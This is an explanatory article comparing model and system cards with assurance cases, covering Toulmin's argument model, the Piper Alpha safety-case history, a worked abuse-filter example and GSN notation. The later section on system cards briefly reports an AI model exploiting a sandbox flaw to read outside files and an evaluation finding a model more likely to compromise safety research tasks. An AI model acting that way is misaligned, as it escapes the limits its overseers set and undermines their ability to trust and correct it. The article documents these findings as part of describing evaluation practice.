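# Assurance cases and model documentation: how each is made, used and checked, and what each leaves out

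## What model documentation and assurance cases are

Model documentation is any structured description of an AI model, its data or the system around it, written for people who did not build it. The best-known form is the model card, a document with set headings that reports a model's intended uses, test results and limits. An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated setting. Engineers call it a safety case when its main claim is that the system is acceptably safe.

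Model cards and assurance cases both go to people who have to decide whether to rely on a system, and both usually contain test results. An assurance case must also draw a conclusion from those results and defend it, which a model card need not do. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safety case as more than a collection of useful information or a checklist of good practices, because it must explain why the information is enough. Under the paper's default, the reader treats the system as unsafe until the argument shows otherwise, whereas a model card sets no such default.

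### An example: a filter for abusive messages

Suppose a company builds a model to block abusive messages before they are delivered. The developers test it on 10,000 messages from a public forum, of which human reviewers have labelled 1,000 abusive and 9,000 harmless. The model blocks 940 of the abusive messages and wrongly blocks 180 of the harmless ones.

The developers report in the model card that the filter blocks 94% of abusive messages and 2% of harmless ones. They also describe the test messages and say that the model suits only English text. A reader can use this to compare the filter with a rival product, but whether 94% is good enough depends on where the filter will run and what it has to achieve there.

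A games company wants to use the filter for its players' chat and writes an assurance case. The main claim is that fewer than 1 in every 1,000 messages sent will be abusive and get through. About 1% of messages in the chat are abusive, or 100 out of every 10,000. The filter stops 94 of these and lets 6 through, which is 0.6 in every 1,000 messages, so the claim holds. If abuse rises to 2% of messages, 12 get through, or 1.2 in every 1,000, and the claim is false even though the filter's score has not changed. The company also needs a reason to think that a score from a public forum applies to a game chat, where players use slang and misspell insults on purpose.

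However, the case covers only its claim. At the same rates, the filter would wrongly block 198 harmless messages in every 10,000, and the argument doesn't address whether players should accept that. A reader would learn about these errors from the card.

### Toulmin's model of argument

Much of the vocabulary for analysing such an argument comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's 1958 book *The Uses of Argument*. Toulmin objected to treating formal logic as a universal science of good reasoning. *The Toulmin Argument Model in Artificial Intelligence* (Verheij, 2009) sets out the six elements that Toulmin found in an argument, using Toulmin's example of a man called Harry.

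Suppose someone claims that Harry is a British subject. Their evidence, or datum, is that Harry was born in Bermuda. The warrant is the rule that connects this datum to the claim, which is that a man born in Bermuda will generally be a British subject. Because the rule holds only generally, the claim needs the qualifier "presumably". The backing is the grounds for accepting the warrant, in this case the statutes on nationality. Rebuttals are circumstances in which the warrant would not apply. For example, Harry's parents might have been aliens, or Harry might have become an American.

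For the message filter, the 94% score is the evidence. The warrant is that the filter will catch about the same share of abuse in the chat as it caught on the forum, because people write similar messages in both places. A comparison of chat messages with the test messages would be backing. A rebuttal would be that players disguise their insults once they know about the filter. Writers on assurance often use the word "defeater" for a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

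Toulmin's six elements do not include a separate one for assumptions. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, describes them in *Argument-based assurance cases* as claims that an author takes as true without further backing. Toulmin came close to the idea when discussing Harry's parents. The fact that they were not aliens does not by itself suggest that Harry is British, but it sets aside one possible rebuttal. An assumption does the same without proof. The games company's 1% figure is evidence if the company counted abusive messages in its chat, but if it guessed, the figure is an assumption and should be labelled as one in the case.

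The terms vary between authors. In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) notes that people in the assurance field use "argument" for what Toulmin called a warrant, while the word traditionally meant the whole case. Using "warrant" for the single step avoids the confusion.

Rushby also thinks Toulmin's influence on the field unfortunate. In logic, a reader can check the reasoning apart from the subject matter: if A implies B, and A is true, then B is true, whatever A and B stand for. Toulmin was concerned with contested fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on the premises, and gave up that separation. Rushby would write each step of an assurance case in the form

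p₁ AND p₂ AND … AND pₙ IMPLIES c

where the p's are premises and c is the claim. For the filter, the premises are that it blocked 94% of abusive messages in the test, that it blocks at least the same share in the chat, and that at most 1% of chat messages are abusive. The claim then follows by arithmetic, and all the doubt sits in the premises. Rushby concedes that it remains to be seen whether this works in practice. The disagreement matters less to someone writing a case than it might seem, since on either view the author has to write down that the filter will do as well in the chat as on the forum, and give a reason to believe it.

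### Model cards and system cards

Model cards were a response to failures that people discovered only after models were in use. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face-recognition systems did not detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionately many errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) complained that the documentation for such models, where there was any, gave buyers very little information about performance or intended use. They proposed releasing every model with a one- to two-page record that includes test results both overall and for separate groups of people.

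Mitchell and colleagues drew on examples from older industries to argue for reporting results separately for each group. Car makers began using crash-test dummies with typically female characteristics only after researchers found that women were more likely than men to suffer serious head injuries in side impacts. Mitchell and colleagues also wanted results for combinations of groups, and cited a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that a company that hired many women and many Black people could not be discriminating against Black women, but the women it hired as secretaries were white and the Black people it hired for its factories were men. Similarly, a message filter could work equally well for men and women, and equally well for two dialects, but still work badly for women who write in one of the dialects.

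Mitchell and colleagues also worried about misuse, so they wanted a card to name the uses that its model does not suit, an idea they took partly from warning labels on food and toys. One of their two sample cards covers a model that detects toxic comments, similar to the filter above. They expected the readers to be developers, companies choosing a model, policymakers, and people affected by a model, who might use the card to seek a remedy.

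A system card is a longer document that covers the model together with the product and safeguards around it. In *Blueprints of Trust*, Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025) compare a model to an engine, which needs a chassis and wheels to go anywhere. They credit Meta with formalising the idea, which rests on the view that risk arises in the whole system and not in the model alone. They suggest making the model card part of the system card or linking the two. An early example is the GPT-4 system card, which OpenAI (2023) published with the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. It covered usage policies, access controls and monitoring for abuse. A system card for the message filter would cover the human moderators, how players appeal against a block, and who can switch the filter off.

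The original template's age is another reason to go beyond it. *EvalCards* (2025) notes that the template predates today's general-purpose models and has a place for ethical considerations but none specifically for safety evaluations.

A document's title is a poor guide to its contents. In 2025, Sidhpurwala and colleagues found that OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing system cards for their leading models, while Google favoured model cards and Microsoft put much the same information in "transparency notes". Meta had 22 system cards, written for ordinary users, on the software behind Facebook and Instagram. *A Framework for Fostering Transparency in Shared Artificial Intelligence Models* (Barclay, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) reviews older, related types of document. Datasheets and data statements describe datasets, and FactSheets describe a whole AI service, which may combine several models.

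### Safety cases and the Piper Alpha fire

Safety cases come from hazardous industries, where an operator had to persuade a regulator that a plant was safe to run. The British nuclear industry began using them for reactor designs in the 1950s, after the Windscale accident of 1957, and the law has required them since 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens gave a general rationale. As Rushby summarises it, those who create a risk should be responsible for controlling it, regulations should set goals instead of prescribing methods, and effort should be proportionate to the risk. After an accident at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, British officials drafted rules along these lines for hazardous sites. The European Community followed with a directive after a dioxin release at Seveso in Italy. Offshore oil and gas kept an older system, under which staff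 needed a permit for each piece of work.

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and a series of fires destroyed Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform run by Occidental, and killed 167 people. According to Offshore Technology's *Piper Alpha Disaster*, 61 survived, and the first leak came from simultaneous maintenance work on a pump and its safety valve.

The government appointed Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, to lead a public inquiry. John Wakeham, the energy secretary, presented the findings to Parliament on 12 November 1990 (Hansard, 1990). Cullen traced the disaster to failures of communication and weak management control. Occidental's senior managers had been too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained. Government inspectors had visited regularly and found faults, and Occidental had been successfully prosecuted. But the system put too little emphasis on auditing how the company managed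 safety, so inspectors could miss the management practices behind the faults they found.

Cullen made 106 recommendations. The main one was that each operator should prepare a safety case for each installation, covering safety management, control of major hazards, and arrangements for refuge, evacuation and rescue. A new installation should not start work until the regulator had accepted its case. Regulations made in 1992 gave existing installations until 30 November 1995, after which operating without an accepted case would be illegal.

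The early record is encouraging but hard to interpret. According to Rushby, reportable accidents in the UK offshore industry fell by more than 75% within a decade, but operators were also fitting emergency shutdown valves and making other engineering changes in those years. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, tried to separate the influences in *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). Of 21 companies in an outside survey, nine said the regulations had directly influenced their safety management systems. Ten of the other twelve named the Cullen report as the main influence. Managers generally liked the idea of a safety case but disliked the paperwork, and one complained of having to write separate cases for installations of identical design. The estimated cost to the industry by the end of 1995 was £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion.

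Early safety cases were often long narratives in which the argument was hard to find. In the late 1970s, British engineers working on a new reactor design with computer-based safety systems began to add an explicit argument linking the evidence to the safety goals. A 1995 study of industrial safety cases, quoted by Rushby, still found that "the onus on discovering the argument was on the reader". During the 1990s, specialists, some drawing on Toulmin, organized the argument into layers of claims and sub-claims, which authors can also show as a diagram.

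The same structure works for properties other than safety, such as security or fairness, and the general term is "assurance case". If the games company claimed that the filter wrongly blocks speakers of two dialects equally often, it would be writing an assurance case but not a safety case.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, quote a definition that requires a safety case to be "compelling, comprehensible and valid" for a given use in a given environment. They add that in established practice, engineers start the case when development starts and maintain it until they retire the system. They criticise much of the work on safety cases for advanced AI because it concentrates on tests around the time of release. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout its design, and getting through testing without a crash is only part of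 the evidence.

### A card as evidence in a case

The two documents can be used together. *AI Safety Assurance*, an online guide, describes teams gathering information from model and data documentation to support their safety claims. CETaS, a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, includes both an assurance case and a system card template in its assurance model for UK national security (CETaS, 2024).

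In the filter example, the games company can cite the developers' model card for the 94% score. The company must still supply the warrant, because the developers tested the filter on a forum and knew nothing about the game. It also needs a reason to trust the card. Barclay and colleagues, citing Mitchell and colleagues, point out that a card's accuracy depends on the integrity of whoever wrote it.

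| | Model card or system card | Assurance case |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A model, or a model with its product and safeguards | A system in a stated setting |
| Main question | What is it for, how did it score and what are its limits? | Does it have this property here, and why believe so? |
| Structure | Set headings | Claims, evidence, warrants and assumptions |
| Author | The developer | The developer or operator seeking approval |
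| Usual reader | Other developers, buyers, policymakers, people affected | A reviewer, then a board or regulator |
| Decision served | Whether a model suits a purpose, and which model to choose | Whether to build, release or keep running the system |

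## Writing a model card or system card

Mitchell and colleagues presented their template at a conference in January 2019. It has nine headings, and they filled it in for two models. One is a smile detector trained on CelebA, a public collection of celebrity photographs. The other is the toxicity classifier in Perspective API, a service that Jigsaw, a sister company of Google, developed for online discussions. Authors can adapt the headings to their own model, and companies may leave out trade secrets.

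### Model details and intended use

Under model details, the author records who developed the model and when, the version, the type of model, the licence and an address for questions. These facts are easy to find, but it is also easy to record them too vaguely. The toxicity card has results for versions 1 and 5 of the classifier, and version 1 did badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian". If the entry were only "a neural network for detecting toxic comments", a buyer couldn't tell which version's results applied. Readers can also use the developer's name to look for conflicts of interest.

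To write the intended-use entry, the card's author has to find out what the developers built the model for and which other uses people are likely to try. Jigsaw's classifier is meant to help human moderators and give people feedback as they write comments. Mitchell and colleagues list fully automated moderation and judgements about particular people as unsuitable uses. The games company in the earlier example wants to block messages before anyone reads them, so it would learn from this entry that it should look for another model or hire moderators.

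The smile detector's card lists emotion detection as an unsuitable use and includes the reason, which is that the people who labelled the photographs judged how faces looked, not how anyone felt. A reader can use that reason to identify other unsuitable uses, such as measuring customer satisfaction. An entry such as "not for harmful purposes" is useless because no buyer would think it applied to them.

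### Factors and metrics

Factors are things that may change how well a model works, such as the people it is used on, the equipment and the surroundings. The card's author lists the factors that probably matter and the factors that the developers tested, and explains any difference between the two lists. For the smile detector, the first list has age, gender, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity. The second has only age and gender, because CelebA came with labels for those. Annotators had guessed both from the photographs, and Mitchell and colleagues want authors to make clear when labels are guesses. Readers can compare the lists and see that nobody tested the detector by skin type, which they couldn't learn from a general warning such as "Performance may vary between groups".

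The author chooses performance measures for the metrics section and explains the choice. A yes-or-no classifier makes two kinds of error, and the count of each can be divided by two different totals, which gives four common error rates. The table shows all four for the message filter. The forum column uses the developers' original test. The chat column is based on the earlier assumptions that 1% of chat messages are abusive and that the filter works as well in chat as on the forum.

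| Error rate | Calculation | Forum test | Game chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | Harmless messages blocked ÷ all harmless messages | 2% | 2% |
| False negative rate | Abusive messages let through ÷ all abusive messages | 6% | 6% |
| False discovery rate | Harmless messages blocked ÷ all messages blocked | 16% | 68% |
| False omission rate | Abusive messages let through ÷ all messages let through | 0.7% | 0.06% |

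In the chat, about two thirds of the messages that the filter blocks would be harmless. Because abuse is rarer there, the same filter has less of it to catch and more harmless text to block by mistake. A developer who reported only the 16% would mislead the games company, even though that figure is correct.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend listing all four rates and explaining which ones the developers cared about most. People can disagree about which rates matter most. The operators of a surveillance system may want few missed detections, while the people under surveillance may want few false alarms.

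The author should also give the decision threshold, the score above which the model's answer counts as a yes. The smile card lists all four error rates at a threshold of 0.5, with 95% confidence intervals. The toxicity card uses a measure that needs no threshold. It reflects how reliably the classifier scores toxic comments higher than harmless ones in a mixture of comments about one group and comments about others.

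An empty entry here would be "99% accurate". In the game chat, a filter that never blocked anything would reach that figure.

### Evaluation data and training data

The author records which evaluation datasets the testers used, why they chose them and how they prepared them. Mitchell and colleagues want some of the data to be public, so that other people can repeat the tests, and some to cover hard cases. For example, a company that builds a model for a workplace where the staff are all similar should test it on those staff and also on people for whom it might work less well, such as children and the elderly.

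The toxicity card usefully explains why its testers wrote template sentences and swapped in words for different groups instead of using real comments. Online abuse targets some groups disproportionately, and the testers wanted both toxic and harmless sentences about every group. The smile card gives only "a basic proof-of-concept" as its reason for using CelebA.

Training data should ideally be described the same way, but companies often can't or won't disclose it. When they don't, Mitchell and colleagues ask for basic details about how the data is spread across groups, and anything else that might help readers anticipate bias. Jigsaw's training data is proprietary, but readers of the card learn that it includes comments from forums such as Wikipedia and the *New York Times*, and that crowd workers labelled a comment toxic if it was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people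 out of a discussion. A buyer who wants to stop threats but tolerate rudeness can see that this definition doesn't suit them.

Entries for the largest current models are vaguer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says the company used "diverse datasets" and filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more detail, including a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 and how the company's web crawler treats sites whose owners don't want it to visit. Neither entry has the breakdown by group.

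### Results by group

The seventh heading, quantitative analyses, is for the results themselves. The author reports them for each factor separately and then for combinations of factors.

Suppose the filter's 9,000 harmless test messages were all in one dialect of English, and the developers add 1,000 harmless messages in a second dialect. The filter wrongly blocks 2% of the first set (180 messages) and 20% of the second (200 messages). Overall, it blocks 380 out of 10,000, or 3.8%. People who write in the second dialect would lose one harmless message in five, ten times the rate for everyone else, but someone who saw only the overall figure would think the filter was just a little worse than before.

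The overall rate also depends on how many messages in each dialect the developers collected. If half of the harmless messages in a game are in the second dialect, the filter will wrongly block 11% of harmless messages. A buyer can calculate this from the separate rates for the two dialects but not from the overall rate of 3.8%.

Splitting the data leaves fewer examples in each group, so Mitchell and colleagues ask for confidence intervals. With 1,000 messages, the 95% interval around the 20% rate runs from about 17.5% to 22.5%. If women wrote only 50 of those messages and the filter blocked 10, the rate for women is also 20%, but the interval runs from about 10% to over 30%. The developers would need more messages from women before drawing any conclusion about them.

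Readers can also use group results to check whether a model meets formal definitions of fairness. "Equality of opportunity" requires equal false negative rates across groups, and "equality of odds" requires equal false positive rates as well. The filter fails equality of odds. The developers can't yet tell whether it meets equality of opportunity, because they added no abusive messages in the second dialect.

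Mitchell and colleagues found similar gaps in both of their examples. When the smile detector reported that an older man was smiling, it was wrong much more often than for other groups. It also missed more smiles among men overall. Version 5 of the toxicity classifier performed much more evenly across identity words than version 1, after the Perspective team had worked on the bias. Users had noticed the problem in version 1, and a team that prepares a card for every launch has a chance to find such a problem before users do.

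### Ethical considerations and caveats

Under ethical considerations, the author has to ask whether the model uses sensitive data, who could suffer from its use and how badly, and what the developers did about it. If nobody knows how likely a harm is, the author should write that the developers considered the question and could not answer it.

Part of the toxicity card's entry is a list of five values, including community and transparency, that would fit almost any product. The rest explains that the classifier ignores a user's history for privacy reasons. This is more useful, because a moderator can take into account that a repeat offender and a first-time commenter will get the same score for the same words.

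The last heading, caveats and recommendations, covers gaps left by the other entries. On the smile card, these include the lack of results by race or skin type and the use of only two gender categories. The toxicity card includes a warning that the template sentences cover a small set of very specific comments. "Further testing is recommended" would be an empty entry because it doesn't name the missing test, so a buyer wouldn't know what to run.

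### Datasheets, FactSheets and audit cards

A model card has little room for the history of a dataset, the service around a model or the circumstances of a test. Other researchers have proposed a document for each.

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) adapts a practice from the electronics industry, where every component comes with a sheet of test results and recommended uses. It lists questions for a dataset's creators in seven groups: why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what it is for, how they distribute it and who maintains it. A model card's author would rarely think to ask some of these questions, such as how much the creators paid crowd workers, or whether people in the data consented and can withdraw their consent.

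The creators of a dataset are supposed to read all the questions before they collect any data. A developer about to gather forum messages for the filter would see a question about whether the sample is representative, and might notice the missing dialect in time to add it. For the same reason, Gebru and colleagues don't want software to fill in the answers. They also say that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) found that people documenting datasets fill in the section on uses most fully and neglect collection and processing.

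*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from IBM, builds on the supplier's declaration of conformity. In that document, a supplier gives written assurance that a product meets a standard, usually based on the supplier's own tests. A FactSheet covers the whole service, such as a speech translator built from several models, because safe components can form an unsafe system.

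In a FactSheet, the supplier reports on performance, as in a model card, and also on safety, security against attacks and "lineage". Lineage is a record of which version was running on any past date, how often the supplier had retrained it and with what data. The supplier may add new test results but may not remove old ones, even unfavourable ones. Any change to the service requires a new version of the document.

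Arnold and colleagues expect software to fill in most of a FactSheet while the developers work, whereas Gebru and colleagues want people to write the documentation by hand. They disagree because they have different aims. Software is better at recording every test, including tests with embarrassing results, but it won't make a developer consider whether the data is suitable. Arnold and colleagues also want standard measures and test conditions, because suppliers may otherwise choose flattering ones.

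Audit cards describe how someone carried out an evaluation. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, ask for six kinds of information:

- who the evaluators were, including their expertise and background
- what they evaluated and for what purpose
- how they did it and how to interpret the scores
- what access to the model they had, and how much time, money and computing power
- who chose and paid them
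- who reviewed the work, and how readers can ask for corrections

Evaluators should justify their choices, state their assumptions and admit the limits of their findings throughout. They can put these in a section of a model card or system card. The games company would learn from that section whether the filter's developers tested their own product.

Staufer and colleagues looked for this information in 20 evaluation reports on advanced AI models from 2023 to 2025. Seven included details of the evaluators' access or other resources. Only three included anything about how the organisation chose its evaluators, conflicts of interest or contracts, and this was usually about the people hired as a human baseline. None included a statement of which changes to the model would make the results obsolete. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report whose authors said they had no review, and explained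 why, would get full marks on that point. Staufer and colleagues concede that evaluators' disclosures would still be hard to verify.

### From model cards to system cards

A model card alone became a poor fit once companies began selling products that combine a model with many other parts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, covers a model with a web browser, a terminal for running code and connections to services such as Google Drive. Terminal access brings its own risks, and OpenAI added safeguards for them. Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues report in *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* that system cards have gradually replaced model cards among the large AI companies.

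Whoever writes a system card has to decide what counts as the system. GPT-5, for example, consisted of a fast model, a slower reasoning model, a router that chose between them, and smaller models as a fallback. According to Khuu and colleagues, OpenAI's card dealt mainly with two of the six models and configurations. The essay *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out that a company can replace the model inside a product without changing anything else. The old card would still look right, but its test results might no longer apply. A useful card therefore lists the exact version of every part.

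A single model exists in several versions. Anthropic, for example, saves "snapshots" of a model during training and also makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. The results in its September 2026 card come from the final snapshots unless otherwise noted. One exception is a test of whether the model could run online influence campaigns. The helpful-only version, which customers can't use, scored high enough to raise concern. This result suggests what the model could do if its safeguards failed, but Anthropic called it inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated targets instead of people.

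Safeguards raise a similar problem. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while approved organisations can apply for Mythos. Testing Mythos is a better way to find out what the model can do, and testing Fable is a better way to find out what most users will encounter. Anthropic's September card notes throughout which of the two was tested. However, its summary says Mythos 5.1 has "more permissive safeguards" than Fable, while its section on testing says Mythos 5.1 has none. A careful reader would want to know which was true of the version used in each test.

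OpenAI ran its main tests of how GPT-6 Astra handles harmful requests without the safeguards around the model, to check the model's own behaviour, but kept its teen protections in place when testing how the model treats teenagers. It built the main tests around cases that its earlier models had handled badly. The failure rates are therefore higher than in ordinary use, and OpenAI warns against reading them as averages. It also warns that scores in earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because the tests, the grading and the company's policies have changed.

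The author should also record who did the testing. Anthropic ran most of the tests for its September card itself, and outside organisations contributed some. During outside testing, a partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment for the test, and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity and reported it. Outsiders can rarely repeat the company's own tests. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the research institute Simula, found that several of the strongest results depended on internal tools, large computing budgets or settings that the public can't use. Simula found the same practices across the industry.

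Finally, someone has to keep the card up to date. OpenAI published the Astra card on 3 September 2026 and had listed six changes by the end of the month. It corrected scores on a health benchmark after finding that it had set up the test wrongly, and it removed a chart that it thought confusing. The rule for FactSheets would have required it to keep the chart. Anthropic (2026) corrected the summary of its June card, which for about two weeks had given the risk from misaligned behaviour as "low" when the relevant section gave it as "very low".

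### How long the cards have become

OpenAI's cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were each one page long. The table combines counts by Khuu and colleagues with the lengths of two more recent Anthropic cards. The length given for the Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card comes from a review, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the System Card*.

| Card | Year | Pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 1 |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 1 |
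| GPT-4 | 2023 | 60 |
| OpenAI o1 | 2024 | 52 |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | About 60 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2025 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2025 | 27 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2026 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | Over 200 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 2026 | 319 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 2026 | 212 |

Cards have not grown steadily, and OpenAI's became shorter again after GPT-5. But the longest cards now have more pages than most buyers will read, and their contents differ greatly from the 2019 headings. The longest chapter in Anthropic's September card, at 49 pages, is about whether the model behaves as the company intends. Capabilities take up 40 pages, and the company's assessment of catastrophic risks takes up 31. Training data gets less than a page. Tests of bias and election integrity get about seven pages, although results by group were the main purpose of the original proposal. Readers have to consult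 a separate usage policy for prohibited uses.

A longer card also gives whoever writes its summary more influence. Simula found that Anthropic had quietly reported worse results on some safety tests of Mythos 5 under a reassuring headline. One of these results came from the UK's AI Safety Institute, which found the model about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Even committed readers skip material. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review by a writer who has covered many of these cards, concentrates on what is new.

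### What the format leaves out

Mitchell and colleagues meant a card to accompany a model after a careful review had found that the model's foreseeable benefits outweighed its foreseeable risks. None of the card's nine headings is for stating or defending that important claim, so an author can complete every section without asserting that the model is safe, fair or fit for any particular job.

The template has no threshold for "safe enough" either. The filter's developers could report that it wrongly blocks 20% of harmless messages in one dialect without having to decide whether that was acceptable. Some system cards use thresholds from the companies' own safety policies. OpenAI reports that Astra reaches its policy's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 falls short of its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic makes its broader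 argument about risk in separate risk reports. A company without such a safety policy could publish an equally long card without mentioning a threshold.

Model cards also have no heading for warrants, the reasons why a result supports a conclusion. After presenting the smile detector's results, Mitchell and colleagues advise that the detector may not suit a diverse audience and may work best for picking out fun moments in a set of photographs. A buyer needs this kind of conclusion, but it appears in the text of their paper and not on the card. Audit cards come closer because evaluators have to justify their methods and explain how a test relates to its goal, though they still don't have to argue that the system is safe to use.

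## Building an assurance case

Writing a model card starts from a set of headings, whereas building an assurance case means starting from a claim and working down to the evidence. Tim Kelly described a six-step method for building an assurance case this way in a 1998 doctoral thesis at the University of York. The Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British engineering body, now includes the method in its guidance.

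### Kelly's six steps

1. State the claim.
2. Define the terms of the claim and the setting in which it applies.
3. Choose a strategy for supporting it.
4. Define the terms of the strategy and record its assumptions.
5. Carry out the strategy, which produces smaller claims, and start again from step 1 with each of them.
6. When a claim is simple enough to need no further argument, name the evidence for it.

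SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) works through the steps for an imaginary factory press. The top claim is that the press is acceptably safe to operate in a particular plant. An author can easily start with a claim that is too specific. If the top claim were that the press has a safety cage, a reader couldn't tell why the cage mattered or whether the press had other dangers.

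In the second step, the author points to documents that describe the press, its operation and the plant. The definitions in these documents also apply to every smaller claim below, so none may contradict them. SCSC leaves "acceptably safe" undefined here because its meaning will become clear from the rest of the argument. This is reasonable for a press, where laws and engineering standards limit what the phrase can mean. An AI company with few outside standards to meet could let "safe" mean whatever its tests showed, so it would do better to put a number in the top claim.

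A strategy is a way of breaking a claim into smaller claims that are easier to support. The case for the press uses two strategies. One is to address every operating hazard that the engineers have identified, and the other is to show that the press complies with every safety standard and regulation that applies to it. SCSC compares a strategy to the note "divide both sides by y" between two lines of algebra, which helps readers follow and check the working.

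The algebra also shows why the fourth step is necessary, since dividing by y is valid only if y isn't zero. For the press, the author attaches the list of hazards to one strategy and the list of standards to the other. If the argument assumes that the engineers found every credible hazard, the author records that assumption. The author can also add a justification, a reason for thinking that the strategy is adequate.

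The first strategy produces a claim for each hazard. The plunger could trap an operator's hands, and the drive machinery could trap their hands or upper body, so the author claims that the engineers have done enough about each of these three hazards. The second strategy produces three more claims, one for each set of rules.

To address the danger that the drive machinery traps someone's hands, the author claims that a safety cage surrounds the motor, clutch and belts, and that the press halts safely if anyone tampers with the cage. An inspection report supports the claim about the cage. The claim about tampering needs more argument, and SCSC leaves it unfinished. Branches can end at different depths. SCSC advises authors to cite the relevant section of a report instead of the whole document, and to make the lowest claim state exactly what the evidence shows.

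Authors often get partway down the argument and find that the evidence for a claim is missing or too weak. If they can't find more, they have to weaken the claim until the evidence supports it. They then have to recheck every claim that depended on it, and may have to weaken the top claim too.

An author can also build an assurance case upwards from the evidence. SCSC describes this method for projects that have run many tests without planning an assurance case. An AI developer with a long model card and no argument is in this position. The author asks what each result shows, writes it as a claim, and looks for larger claims that several results support together. SCSC recommends the method only to experienced authors, who should not bend the evidence to fit the conclusion they want.

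Feakins and colleagues' criticism that safety depends on decisions throughout the design also applies to a case written after the tests. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, similarly complain that many methods for assessing and auditing AI come too late. They would use Kelly's steps throughout a project, for goals such as fairness and explainability as well as safety. They think model cards and datasheets are useful but "nowhere near enough", because the people building the system also have to change how they work.

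### Two notations

Authors often draw the argument as a diagram so readers can see which claims rest on which evidence. According to *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025), the most common notation is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Another is Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE). Both build on Toulmin's ideas.

Researchers at York began developing GSN in the early 1990s. Its vocabulary takes some getting used to, because a claim is a "goal" and a reference to evidence is a "solution". The main symbols are:

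- a rectangle for a goal
- a parallelogram for a strategy
- a circle for a solution
- a rounded box for context, such as a definition or a description of the setting
- an oval marked A for an assumption, or J for a justification
- a small hollow diamond under any goal or strategy that the author has not yet developed

Arrows with solid heads run from each goal to whatever supports it, and arrows with hollow heads run to context, assumptions and justifications. The arrows must not form a loop, because a claim would then support itself.

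*Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*, from Adelard, the British safety consultancy that developed CAE, defines a claim as a statement that a reader can assess as true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". In CAE, an "argument" is only the warrant for a claim, meaning the reason why the evidence supports it.

The choice of notation affects what an author is likely to forget. GSN has separate symbols for assumptions and context, so a diagram with none of them looks suspicious. But GSN authors may leave out the strategy when they think it obvious, so readers see a claim resting on others with no reason given. CAE has a separate place for this reason, called the warrant. Neither notation checks the reasoning, and SCSC warns that putting an argument into GSN does not make it true.

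### Five ways to break up a claim

Kelly's method leaves the author free to choose almost any strategy. Bloomfield and Netkachova (2014), in *Building Blocks for Assurance Cases*, analysed the structure of real cases and proposed five standard steps for use in CAE: decomposition, concretion, substitution, calculation and evidence incorporation.

The message filter illustrates all of them. Suppose the games company decides that threats of violence need stricter treatment than other abuse. The developers retune the filter to block anything that resembles a threat, even if that means blocking more harmless messages. They then test it on 3,000 real threats from the game's chat, and it blocks them all.

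| Step | What happens to the claim | What else must be true |
|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | "The chat service protects players from threats" splits into "The filter stops nearly all threats" and "Moderators deal quickly with the rest" | Threats can't reach players by another route, such as a username |
| Concretion | "Nearly all" becomes a number: the filter misses at most 1 in 1,000 threats | That rate is low enough |
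| Substitution | A claim about threats in the chat becomes a claim about threats like those in the test | The test threats resemble the ones in real use |
| Calculation | The miss rate follows from "The filter missed none of 3,000 test threats" | The tests were independent |
| Evidence incorporation | The claim about the test rests on a section of the test report | The report is accurate and covers the version in use |

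The table, read from top to bottom, is a small assurance case. It is incomplete because the claim about the moderators has no argument yet. In GSN, the hollow diamond would mark that claim.

The right-hand column matters most to a reviewer. With those conditions added, each step takes the form that Rushby recommends, where the only doubt is about whether the premises are true. In SCSC's example of decomposition, a system is argued to be safe because each of its three subsystems is safe. That follows only if the subsystems are also safe in combination. A browser and a terminal might each be harmless on their own, but an AI agent with both could download a malicious program and run it.

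Concretion relies instead on a judgement that the company has to make and defend. No test can show that 1 in 1,000 is low enough, because that depends on how much harm a missed threat does and what it would cost to catch more.

### What 3,000 tests without a miss can show

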